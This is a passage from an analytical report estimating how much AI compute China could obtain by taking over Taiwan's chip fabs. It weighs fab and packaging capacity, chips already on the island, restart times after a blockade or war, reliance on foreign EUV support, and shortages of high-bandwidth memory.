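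If Beijing controlled TSMC's fabs and were willing to give up phone and PC chips, packaging would limit its output of AI chips well before logic wafers did. TSMC completed about 3.4 million wafers on N3 and the N5 family in 2025, and the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of its advanced-node capacity. Using all 1.3 million packaging wafers of 2026 for B200s would take about a million logic wafers. Chiam and colleagues describe N3 wafers as the main bottleneck in 2026, with the shortage of CoWoS packaging easing. That is true for companies that compete for TSMC's capacity, but a government that controlled the fabs could stop making phone chips.

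At 34 H100e per packaging wafer, TSMC's CoWoS lines could in theory produce about 44 million H100e in 2026 and 68 million in 2027. The 2027 total would be considerably higher if the lines packaged only Rubin chips.

### What the customers actually ship

Estimating from sales gives a lower figure for 2026, about 32 million H100e, of which Nvidia accounts for an estimated 23 million. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI forecast first-quarter shipments of 441,000 chips, worth about 0.8 million H100e. According to Epoch, Broadcom, which handles production of the TPUs, then shipped 1 million H100e in the second quarter and 2 million in the third. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 30% in its fourth quarter. If TPU shipments rose by the same percentage, Google's total for the year would be about 6.4 million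 H100e.

AMD and Amazon account for much less compute. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives AMD 226,000 H100e and Amazon 221,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, they would add 1.8 million H100e over a year, bringing the four companies' total to about 31 million.

Extrapolating the growth trend gives almost the same estimate. Together, the companies in Voronoi's ranking, including Huawei, shipped about 4.5 million H100e in that quarter. If shipments have since grown 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch estimates, the total for 2026 is about 33 million H100e, or 32 million without Huawei. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all these numbers come from Epoch or use its methods.

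The packaging estimate is a better check because it starts from capacity instead of revenue. Chips enter packaging about eight weeks before they are sold, so those sold in 2026 were packaged between November 2025 and October 2026, when average capacity was closer to 90,000 wafers a month. The leading designers were also using only about 84% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. Adjusting for both lowers the theoretical 44 million to about 31 million. The match with the earlier estimate is partly luck, because the calculation treats every chip as a B200, while the real mix includes weaker TPUs and much stronger Rubins.

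Growth of 2.5-fold would mean about 80 million H100e in 2027. Epoch AI forecasts slower growth for Nvidia, with production reaching nearly 100 million in 2028. Steady growth from 23 million would put Nvidia at about 48 million in 2027. If other designers kept their present share, the whole industry would ship about 67 million that year.

### Production outside Taiwan

Not all of this compute depends on plants in Taiwan. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, and other companies do some of the packaging. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to the American firm Amkor to package H200s meant for China. Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB, to different degrees. In June, TrendForce put new capacity at outside packaging firms at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, though some of those firms, such as ASE, are Taiwanese.

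Arizona could matter a lot, because a small number of wafers yields a large amount of compute. A plant that devoted 10,000 wafers a month to Blackwell dies would supply 5.5 million H100e a year, a sixth of the world total. But American buyers cannot immediately use dies from Arizona if the only free packaging lines are in Taiwan.

TSMC is still building most of its newest capacity in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes plans to start mass production on the next node, N2, at five facilities within a year, all in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports two more packaging plants for the Chiayi county cluster, which is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

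Deducting 15% for production outside Taiwan seems reasonable, but the figure is a guess. It corresponds to about 9,000 wafers a month of Blackwell logic made and packaged abroad, and it reduces the 2026 total from 32 million H100e to about 27 million.

### Redirected output against China's flow and stock

Huawei's output of 880,000 H100e is used here as a proxy for China's flow of new chips, though it leaves out smaller Chinese designers. The most recent estimate of China's existing stock, from the Institute for Progress, is 4.6 million H100e, including rented chips.

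| Share of Taiwan's normal output | New compute a year (H100e) | Compared with Huawei's output | China's stock after one year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 million | 31 times | 32.5 million |
| 50% | 13.5 million | 15 times | 19 million |
| 10% | 2.7 million | 3 times | 8.2 million |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5.5 million |

At full output, Taiwan's fabs would take about two months to make chips with as much total compute as Chinese developers now have. At half output they would take about four months, and at a tenth, about 20 months.

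The fabs would be useful even if they ran poorly. At 3% of normal output, they would supply as much compute as Huawei does. Nvidia's 2026 output alone is about 26 times Huawei's, so a tenth of it would be about 2.6 times Huawei's. That tenth would exceed Huawei's output even on Epoch's highest figures for Huawei.

A small share of Taiwan's normal chip output would not transform China's position. With a tenth of it, China would end the year with about 50% more compute than it would otherwise have had. That is useful, but much less than people who expect a direct gain usually have in mind. For a gain that large, the fabs would have to run at closer to half of normal output for long enough to fill data centres.

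In 2027, Taiwan's normal output would be roughly 57 to 68 million H100e after the same 15% deduction. The Institute for Progress expects China's stock to reach 8.8 million H100e by then. Taiwan's output would therefore be 6 to 8 times China's stock, compared with about 6 times in 2026, so delaying a takeover by a year would hardly change the ratio.

All these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median. Applied to Taiwan's full 2026 output, that gives a range of 18 to 40 million H100e, or 1.8 to 4 million for a tenth of it. The estimates of past sales have some outside support. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database reports that its model gives 2.54 million, about 15% too few.

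The 2026 forecast has a different weakness, its dependence on Rubin. If all 5.9 million of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, they would amount to about 15 million H100e instead of 23 million. To make up the difference, Nvidia would have to ship more than a million Rubins, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of July. If all Rubin shipments slipped into 2027, Taiwan's 2026 output would be about 20 million H100e, still more than 20 times Huawei's.

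### Chips and wafers already on the island

Beijing could also seize the chips in Taiwan at the time. This would be a one-off gain, and part of it would not require restarting the fabs.

Nvidia's inventory gives an idea of the scale. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion each of unfinished and finished goods, valued at what they cost to make. Epoch attributes 70% to 80% of this inventory to AI chips. At a production cost of $6,400 per chip, the AI chips among the unfinished goods were equivalent to about a million Blackwells, or 2.6 million H100e. The finished goods included about 700,000 H200s, reportedly meant for China, and perhaps 740,000 Blackwells, which together come to another 2.6 million H100e. The conversion from dollars to chips is rough because most of the Blackwells were B300s, which cost more to make, and some of the unfinished goods were bare logic dies, which cost much less.

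The accounts do not show where these goods were. Most of the unfinished chips were probably with TSMC and its packaging partners, but the finished ones could have been in warehouses anywhere.

Production times offer a second estimate of the stock of unfinished chips. Epoch estimates that TSMC completes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging begins about two weeks after the wafers are done. Taiwan's plants now produce an average of about 520,000 H100e a week, so roughly 5 million H100e should be between a completed wafer and a sale. Late in the year, when output is well above the average, the stock could be 7 million. This fits Nvidia's accounts, which show unfinished chips equal to about 11 weeks of sales at the late-2025 rate.

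Only the finished chips would be usable immediately. If they stay on the island for two to four weeks after their final test, Beijing would get 1 to 2 million H100e. That is more than Huawei makes in a year and between a fifth and nearly half of China's present stock. The other 3 to 5 million would be usable only if the packaging and test lines ran. Most of these chips would already have their memory, since it has to be on hand before packaging starts. Nvidia had also bought about $1.4 billion of memory in advance, by Epoch's assumptions, which is enough for roughly half a million more B200s, though some of it may have been outside Taiwan.

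How many finished chips Beijing found would depend on how it took control. Chips are small and valuable, and with a few weeks' warning their owners could fly most of them out. A blockade that stopped exports while the fabs kept working would instead add about half a million H100e to the island's warehouses every week. In a war, the owners or the Taiwanese authorities might destroy what they could not move. Under a negotiated settlement, Beijing would probably seize no chips, because they would still belong to Nvidia, Google and the other companies that ordered them.

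## Whether the fabs would run, and how soon

Seizing the chips already on the island would give China a one-time supply. Any more would have to come from working fabs, which depend on foreign suppliers far more than most factories do. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's plants inoperable. NBC Bay Area quotes him as saying that they need a "real-time connection with the outside world" for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. The dependence is real, although Liu had a reason to stress it because he wanted to discourage an attack.

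Under a blockade, Taiwan's power stations would run short of gas within two weeks. The fabs would run out of fresh photoresist within months, but some of their machines could work for perhaps a year without their makers' help.

### EUV machines and their upkeep

ASML's EUV machines are the hardest input to replace. Inside each one, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce 13.5-nanometre light, which mirrors direct onto the wafer. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), each machine has more than 100,000 parts. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, and TRUMPF, also German, makes the laser. TRUMPF reports that its lasers are available more than 99% of the time, and it relies on its own service network and spare parts when a laser stops.

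The collector, the large mirror that gathers the light, wears out steadily. In 2021 a collector's performance dropped by 10% after about 46 days of running, according to ASML figures summarised in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. If the loss continued at that rate and nothing else failed, a machine would have about two-thirds of its original light after six months and 43% after a year, and it would print wafers correspondingly more slowly. TSMC could fit a new collector in less than eight hours, according to ASML slides from 2019, but only while it had spares. Newer collectors probably last longer. Other parts fail too, and even with ASML's full support, the machines in Chen's summary were available only 75% to 95% of the time.

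The Taipei Times (2024) carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines if China invades. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. Both companies declined to comment. The same sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, although TSMC does some routine maintenance itself.

A shut-off would therefore make the fabs stop sooner than they would have anyway. It would mainly deny Beijing the months in which they could have run on their existing parts and chemicals, and those months could be valuable.

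China has no replacement for these EUV machines in 2026. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that Reuters found a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

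In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Landau Flint showed a prototype of only the EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. The Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) cites a published power of just over 15 watts for one of the company's models, sustained for more than 100 hours. ASML's customers were already running sources at 250 watts in 2021. Even a low-power Chinese source is three to five years from volume production, according to World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早*, and the laser, the tin droplet generator and the collector are still the hardest parts.

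Captured machines would give Chinese engineers working examples to study and take apart, which might speed up their own programme but would not quickly produce spares. TrendForce relays a 2025 report that Chinese engineers damaged one of ASML's older, simpler machines while trying to reverse-engineer it and had to ask ASML for help.

### The other machines

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply most of the advanced equipment that deposits, etches, cleans and inspects the layers on a wafer. According to an older SemiAnalysis count, Tokyo Electron had the entire market for the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it. TrendForce notes that all this equipment needs regular calibration, new parts and software updates, and that outside repair firms struggle to replace the original makers.

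The best guide to how long such machines keep working without servicing by their makers is deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method that SMIC uses. ASML services its DUV machines about every six months. According to a Center for a New American Security report summarised by TrendForce, ending this service would sharply degrade China's most capable DUV machines within a year.

This is also where Chinese substitutes are strongest. ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026) reports that Naura became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment in 2025, and that etching machines from AMEC, another Chinese firm, are close to the cutting edge. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines, a more precise kind that prints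 through a layer of water. Planned output is about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

Engineers at TSMC tune each manufacturing step to the equipment that performs it, so they would have to requalify the process every time they replaced a machine, such as an etcher, with a Chinese one.

### Chemicals, gases and software

Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Suppliers reformulate it for each new node, and three Japanese firms, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, make nearly 85% of the EUV grade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu already produce photoresist in Taiwan, and JSR plans to start in 2028. Beijing would therefore capture some of that production along with the fabs, but the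 photoresist plants would presumably still need ingredients and specialists from Japan.

TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage* (2026) reports that large chipmakers hold enough key materials to last from several weeks to a few months. They cannot stockpile much more, because high-end photoresist keeps for only three to six months, according to TrendForce. In 2025, Chinese suppliers met less than 1% of China's own demand for ArF photoresist, the grade that immersion DUV machines use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. Even a good Chinese product would take time to adopt, because chipmakers typically need about a year to requalify a photoresist when a supplier changes only an ingredient, and longer for leading nodes.

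Helium, which fabs use for cooling and leak detection, looks less critical than it once did. Taiwan bought about 86% of its helium from Qatar in 2025 and had no strategic reserve when war closed the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Taiwanese chip companies began to face shortages in the third week (Bruyas 2026, *Taiwan's chip sector calls for strategic helium stockpiles*). But the fabs kept running because they found other suppliers and because TSMC's recycling systems can recover up to 80% to 90% of the gas (Simorre 2026, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*). TSMC reported no significant impact. Beijing could probably also buy helium from Russia or Qatar, neither of which takes part in American chip controls.

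Software is harder to assess from outside. Installed programs would mostly keep working for a while, but fabs need updates from the equipment makers, and chip designers depend on American design software. The US government cut off sales of that design software to China for about five weeks in 2025. Chinese firms sell alternatives, but not a complete set of tools for the most advanced nodes.

### Power and water

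Liquefied natural gas generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and the island stores about 11 days' worth. The legal minimum rises to 14 days in 2027, according to The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo As Middle East War Puts Chokeholds*. Once the gas ran out, Taiwan could sustain roughly half its normal electricity use, mostly from coal, according to Domino Theory's calculations.

TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so a government willing to black out homes and other factories could keep the fabs supplied for some time. The grid would have to stay stable, because even a short interruption can ruin the wafers in the machines.

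Power is the one major input Beijing could restore by itself after a coerced takeover, since it would only have to let the fuel ships through. During the Hormuz crisis, Beijing told Taiwan that unification would bring "full interconnection" and solve the island's energy shortages. After a war, crews might first have to repair power stations, substations and ports.

Water would be a minor problem unless fighting damaged the waterworks. The fabs draw it from Taiwan's own reservoirs, and they purify and recycle it themselves. During the severe drought of 2021, TSMC trucked in water and kept producing.

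### Why the mainland could not take over the lines

Beijing might consider shipping the EUV machines to the mainland, where it would have firmer control. *Supply chain geometry*, an unsigned online guide, says one machine weighs 165 tonnes and takes 250 engineers six months to install. Even if those figures are only roughly right, China would need ASML's specialists for the move, and ASML would have no reason to send them. Each machine would also need a prepared cleanroom, and engineers would then have to match it again to the masks, photoresists and other equipment it works with. Moving the line would therefore lose the main advantage of a captured fab, which is that it has already been tuned.

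SMIC's staff could not simply replace TSMC's. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it, so SMIC has no experience of running one in production. Its engineers instead expose the same layer several times with DUV machines. That takes skill, but the American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that the yield is as low as 20% on the 5-nanometre process SMIC is developing.

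Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that controlling particles and managing the hydrogen inside EUV machines takes decades of accumulated know-how. Ahn was talking about building a Chinese EUV system, but much of the same knowledge goes into running one.

Running the fabs would require TSMC's own engineers to stay. In a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason think Taiwan is unlikely to evacuate its most important staff to keep China from using the fabs. The organisers would have to work out who was irreplaceable, and the plan would succeed only if those people were willing to return when needed. Most engineers would therefore probably still be in Taiwan after a takeover, though they might not want to work.

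The history of SMIC suggests that at least some Taiwanese engineers would work in captured fabs, though people who expect the fabs to stand idle doubt it. Liang Mong-song, who led SMIC's work on 7-nanometre chips, once ran research at TSMC, and many other Taiwanese engineers have moved to mainland firms for higher pay. But those engineers chose to go, and their new employer was not an occupying power. After a settlement or a bloodless takeover, many engineers would stay at work because they had mortgages and families and lacked other jobs in their field. After a war that had killed thousands of Taiwanese, Beijing could force engineers to show up much more easily than it could make them work carefully.

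The equipment makers' engineers are a separate problem. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff worldwide, who would follow instructions from the company or their governments.

### How long other fabs took to recover

Fabs have recovered from accidents in anything from a few days to about half a year.

| Fab and event | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan: earthquake, April 2024 | More than 70% of tools within 10 hours, all within three days |
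| Samsung, Texas: power cut in a winter storm, February 2021 | About six weeks to near-normal production |
| Renesas, Japan: fire, March 2021 | Four weeks to restart, 14 weeks to full capacity |
| Renesas, Japan: earthquake, March 2011 | Under three months to restart, about six and a half months to full capacity |
| TSMC, Taiwan: contaminated photoresist, January 2019 | Lost wafers cost $550 million in revenue that quarter; TSMC planned to make most of it up in the next |

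The Samsung case is the most useful one for judging the effects of a blockade. Nothing hit the plant, and the local utility warned Samsung before cutting the power, yet production took six weeks to recover. TSMC could recover quickly from the 2024 earthquake because its fabs kept power and no EUV machine was damaged.

In each of these cases, the owner, suppliers and customers all wanted the fab to run again. In 2011, up to 2,500 people a day from carmakers, equipment firms and other outside companies helped at the Renesas plant. In 2019, TSMC could replace the bad photoresist with a good batch. A hostile takeover would affect all of Taiwan's fabs at once, and the companies with the right parts and specialists might be forbidden to help. The Renesas plant also made much simpler chips than TSMC's, without EUV lithography.

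TSMC's plant in Arizona shows roughly how long a leading fab takes to start up when everyone cooperates but the site and much of the workforce are new. TSMC began building in 2021, installed the first equipment in December 2022 and started volume production in late 2024. It had planned to start earlier in 2024, but in 2023 it announced a delay because it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. A captured fab would already have its machines in place and its process working, which could save most of the two years between installing equipment and volume production. But Beijing might not have TSMC's experts or ASML's full support, both of which Arizona had.

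The Nexperia dispute was a fight over control, with no physical damage. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, sells simple chips, many of them to carmakers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block major company decisions, and a court then suspended the Chinese chief executive. On 4 October Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70% of its chips. By the end of the month the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese branch had told its staff to follow only local orders. Carmakers were cutting production within weeks.

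Beijing then began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the two halves of Nexperia stayed at odds. The Chinese branch looked for wafers from Chinese suppliers, which it could do because its chips are simple. Nobody in China makes a substitute for an N3 wafer, and a divided TSMC would have far more to lose than Nexperia if its plants were cut off from its foreign partners.

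Two Chinese memory makers have already lost support from foreign equipment suppliers. In October 2018 Washington barred American firms from supplying Fujian Jinhua, and the equipment makers withdrew their engineers. The company had not yet reached mass production, and its plans to do so collapsed within about five months. American suppliers pulled their staff out of Yangtze Memory in October 2022, but that company kept producing and later expanded with more Chinese equipment. It had a mature process, experienced staff and no EUV machines. TSMC's fabs also have mature processes and experienced staff, but they would lose that experience if their engineers left, and their newest nodes depend on ASML for EUV machines.

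### What the fabs could make without full support

Beijing could get some useful output from captured fabs in at least two ways, even if foreign suppliers refused to deal with it. Arguments that the fabs would stand idle leave out the possibility of partial production.

Beijing could finish the wafers already on the line. A wafer for an advanced chip spends three to four months in the fab, so the fabs always hold three to four months of production. At Taiwan's normal rate of 27 million H100 equivalents a year, that is 7 to 9 million, more than all the compute Chinese developers have now. The average wafer is half finished, so completing them all would take less than two months' normal supply of photoresist, which the fabs may well have in stock. This would work only if the power stayed on, the staff kept working, nobody disabled the EUV machines and China could find enough memory for the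 finished chips. Those conditions could hold in a coerced takeover but almost certainly not in a war.

The other way is to fall back on older nodes. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process does not use EUV, so SMIC's engineers would understand most of it. Chinese fabs also have experience keeping DUV machines running without ASML. Tom's Hardware reports that they buy second-hand parts and hire independent engineers, including some former lithography specialists, to install them.

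The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC by deception show what such a line could contribute. A wafer holds about 77 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C. At an assumed yield of 65%, Huawei's 3 million dies came from about 60,000 wafers. Those dies provide as much compute as a million H100s, or about 17 H100e per wafer. A captured line that completed 10,000 such wafers a month would supply 2 million H100e a year. That is less than a tenth of Taiwan's present output but more than twice Huawei's.

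An embargo would affect older nodes to some degree, since they too need Japanese photoresist. When Shin-Etsu paused supplies in 2021, SMIC's efficiency reportedly fell by around 20%. If Japan cut off all of China, SMIC's fabs and the captured ones would compete for the same photoresist stocks.

The largest uncertainty is how long an embargo would last. Yadav and Reason expect governments to impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could sustain them, because the damage to everyone would be so great. The Nexperia dispute supports their doubt, since both governments made concessions within two months once car factories began to stop. ASML would also have money at stake, because China accounted for about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to Potkin, and TSMC is its biggest EUV customer.

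The Dutch government, however, has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, through several changes of government in The Hague and Washington and despite ASML's interest in selling them. A general trade embargo might well collapse while a narrow ban on EUV parts and service lasted for many years. In that case, production would recover at the older nodes but not at the newest ones.

### Restart times for the three routes

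Before a fab that has stopped completely can deliver AI chips again, staff must restore power, gases and clean air, then inspect and repair the equipment. They must requalify it by running test wafers and comparing the results with earlier ones before they can start wafers for sale. A modern 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and fabs usually take a day to a day and a half per layer, so a wafer takes about three to four months. Packaging, testing and delivery add another two to three months. Yield and volume recover last, because the first wafers after a long stop usually have more defects.

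In the estimates below, restart time runs until output reaches half of normal, about the level at which redirection would transform China's position. Both columns assume that foreign suppliers serve the fabs. The durations for the first three stages are largely judgements, based on the accidents above plus a large allowance for war damage.

| Stage | Coerced takeover after a clean stop (months) | War, with the fabs largely intact (months) |
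|---|---|---|
| Restore power, gases and staffing | 0–2 | 3–12 |
| Inspect and repair equipment | 1–2 | 3–12 |
| Requalify the process | 1–3 | 2–6 |
| Pass wafers through the line | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Package, test and deliver | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Recover yield and volume | 0–6 | 4–12 |
| Total | 7–20 | 17–49 |

Some stages could overlap, which would shorten the totals a little. Delays could also compound, especially if every fab needed the same specialists.

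Under a negotiated settlement, the fabs would keep running, and the delay would depend on whose chips they made. If the settlement let Chinese companies buy existing American designs, deliveries could begin at once. A Chinese design ready for TSMC's process would take about six months from first wafer to finished chip. Huawei's current chips are designed for SMIC, and adapting them to TSMC's newest nodes would probably add at least a year.

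After a **coerced takeover**, fabs that had fully stopped would take seven to 20 months to restart. If they kept running throughout, there could be almost no delay, but Beijing would have to let in fuel and chemicals during the blockade. The range also depends on suppliers accepting the new owner. If they refused, the fabs would probably run down over six to 12 months, or stop much sooner if someone disabled the EUV machines. Beijing would then have only the older nodes.

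**If China took Taiwan by war, getting the fabs running again would take about one and a half to four years if foreign suppliers came back.** They probably would not come back that soon. Without them, China might get some of the older lines working within one to three years, but the newest nodes would have to wait until Chinese firms could service EUV machines or build their own, which on present evidence means the early 2030s at best. If the fighting or the defenders destroyed the cleanrooms, China would have to build new fabs in their place.

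## Whether China could find enough high-bandwidth memory

A restarted fab produces logic dies, which must be packaged with HBM, the stacked memory that feeds them data, before they can be used for AI. Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. US rules have barred all three from selling HBM to China since December 2024. If every Taiwanese logic line produced chips for Beijing in 2026, Chinese-made HBM would be enough for about 1% of them.

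### The scarcest input sets the output

Whichever of logic, memory and packaging is scarcest limits production:

finished chips = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (usable HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packages the lines can complete)

When high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits AI chip production, extra logic chips do not raise output. In 2025 the four leading American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that memory will remain the bottleneck through 2027.

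Memory also limits Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecasts that Chinese fabs could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that domestic memory would be enough for only about 300,000. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected Huawei to get far fewer large dies from Chinese fabs, between 800,000 and 850,000, according to *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (Tom's Hardware). Even that would be enough for about 400,000 two-die chips, more than the domestic HBM could supply.

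Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Taiwanese logic China could pair with its own memory. The 240,000 chips carry 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the HBM made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and everything from the much smaller XMC, so all Chinese designers together would have about 30 million GB. For 2028, Epoch estimates that ten times Huawei's domestic supply would be worth just over $40 billion at $15 per GB, which implies about 270 million GB for Huawei and 400 million GB for all of China.

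Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB and has about the same rating as the B200, 2.5 H100e.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM | 30 million GB | 400 million GB |
| B300-class chips it could fill | 104,000 | 1.4 million |
| Compute of those chips | 0.26 million H100e | 3.5 million H100e |
| Taiwan's output at the 2026 rate | 27 million H100e | 27 million H100e |
| Share of Taiwan's AI logic left unused | 99% | 87% |

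TSMC's N5-family lines could make the logic for all of China's 2026 HBM in about a day, and for its 2028 HBM in about two weeks.

Beijing could store the unused dies until memory arrived, as Huawei did with its TSMC dies, though they would age in the meantime. The same shortage would affect wafers already in production at the time of a takeover. Those wafers could yield 7 to 9 million H100e, but the memory Nvidia bought in advance would be enough to complete only about 1.3 million.

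### CXMT's output

CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that the South Korean firms began shipping in 2022. Mint reports that only a fifth of the output is usable as of December 2026. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, between 25% and 30% of the eight-layer stacks survive production, and some of those fail later quality checks, so about 80% are rejected overall. The difficulties include the vertical connections through the silicon, of which a stack can have around 3,000, and aligning and bonding the layers.

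CXMT has similar problems with the next generation, HBM3E. Its yield is 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, according to The Standard. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory.

Epoch's estimate for 2026 may well be too high. In it, CXMT raises its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. But in April, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering materials only in sample quantities. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. XMC has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but no production has been confirmed.

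The forecast for 2028 depends on CXMT reaching 100,000 HBM wafers a month. Micron, the smallest of the three leading HBM makers, is aiming for about that many by the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Micron’s HBM Target Challenge to Samsung* (2026).

CXMT has a lot of room to improve. Raising the usable share from 20% to SK Hynix's 70% would multiply its output by 3.5 without using more wafers. It also has plenty of money, having made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM is due by the end of the year. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year with its own designs.

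If Beijing gained working fabs in 2027, it would have very little Chinese high-bandwidth memory to package with the dies. But if a war kept the fabs idle until 2030, CXMT would have had several years to catch up, and the lack of support for EUV machines would probably be a bigger obstacle than memory.

### Stockpiles and smuggling

China bought a large stock of foreign HBM just before the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement. At 16 GB each, the 13 million stacks held about 208 million GB, seven times what Chinese makers might supply in 2026.

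Most of China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory is gone, and Huawei is using up the rest this year. The stockpiled memory would also be a poor fit for Taiwan's newest chips because it is mostly HBM2E, two generations behind what the B300 uses.

Smuggling continues on a smaller scale. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled HBM for 2026 is about 8 million GB, enough for 80,000 Huawei chips. Epoch calls this highly speculative because its method counts unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as smuggling. Patel and colleagues, who exposed those two channels, concluded in 2025 that both had since closed, though others may exist. The Standard reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

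Epoch also tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, which is still only 11% of Nvidia's. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so the smuggled memory would bring Huawei level. But because Huawei's logic dies are weaker, Nvidia's chips would provide about nine times as much compute per gigabyte.

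This result does not apply to redirection, because Taiwan would provide better logic. With chips that use memory as efficiently as Nvidia's, Huawei's domestic HBM in 2028 could support about 9 million H100e instead of 1 million, without any smuggling. That is an upper bound, because Nvidia's 2028 chips are designed for HBM4 or its successor and CXMT is still struggling with HBM3E. Still, the gain from Taiwanese logic would be larger than in the B300 example if Beijing could obtain newer designs and adapt them to Chinese memory.

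Smuggling also could not plausibly supply enough HBM for the extreme case. Epoch assumes that Nvidia will use 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, so smugglers would need to divert about 40% of world supply. Diverting that much would require the consent of the manufacturers, and probably of their governments.

### Doing without HBM

Huawei already makes one chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably doesn't use HBM. It has the same logic as the 950DT but appears to use something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Epoch infers this partly from a picture in which the memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM, although Tom's Hardware describes the memory on a card built around the chip as HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large volumes. Huawei's planned 750,000 units would need about 96 million GB of memory, three times China's domestic HBM supply for the year.

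The 950PR's drawback is its low bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory. It manages 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the 950DT and 8 for the B300. Slow memory matters less in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because the chip processes many words at once and uses each piece of data repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, the model generates long answers and learns from how well they score. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the chip has to keep rereading the model's parameters. When bandwidth is the limit, the 950PR can generate text at most 40% as fast as the 950DT. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading models that rely on modern reinforcement learning.

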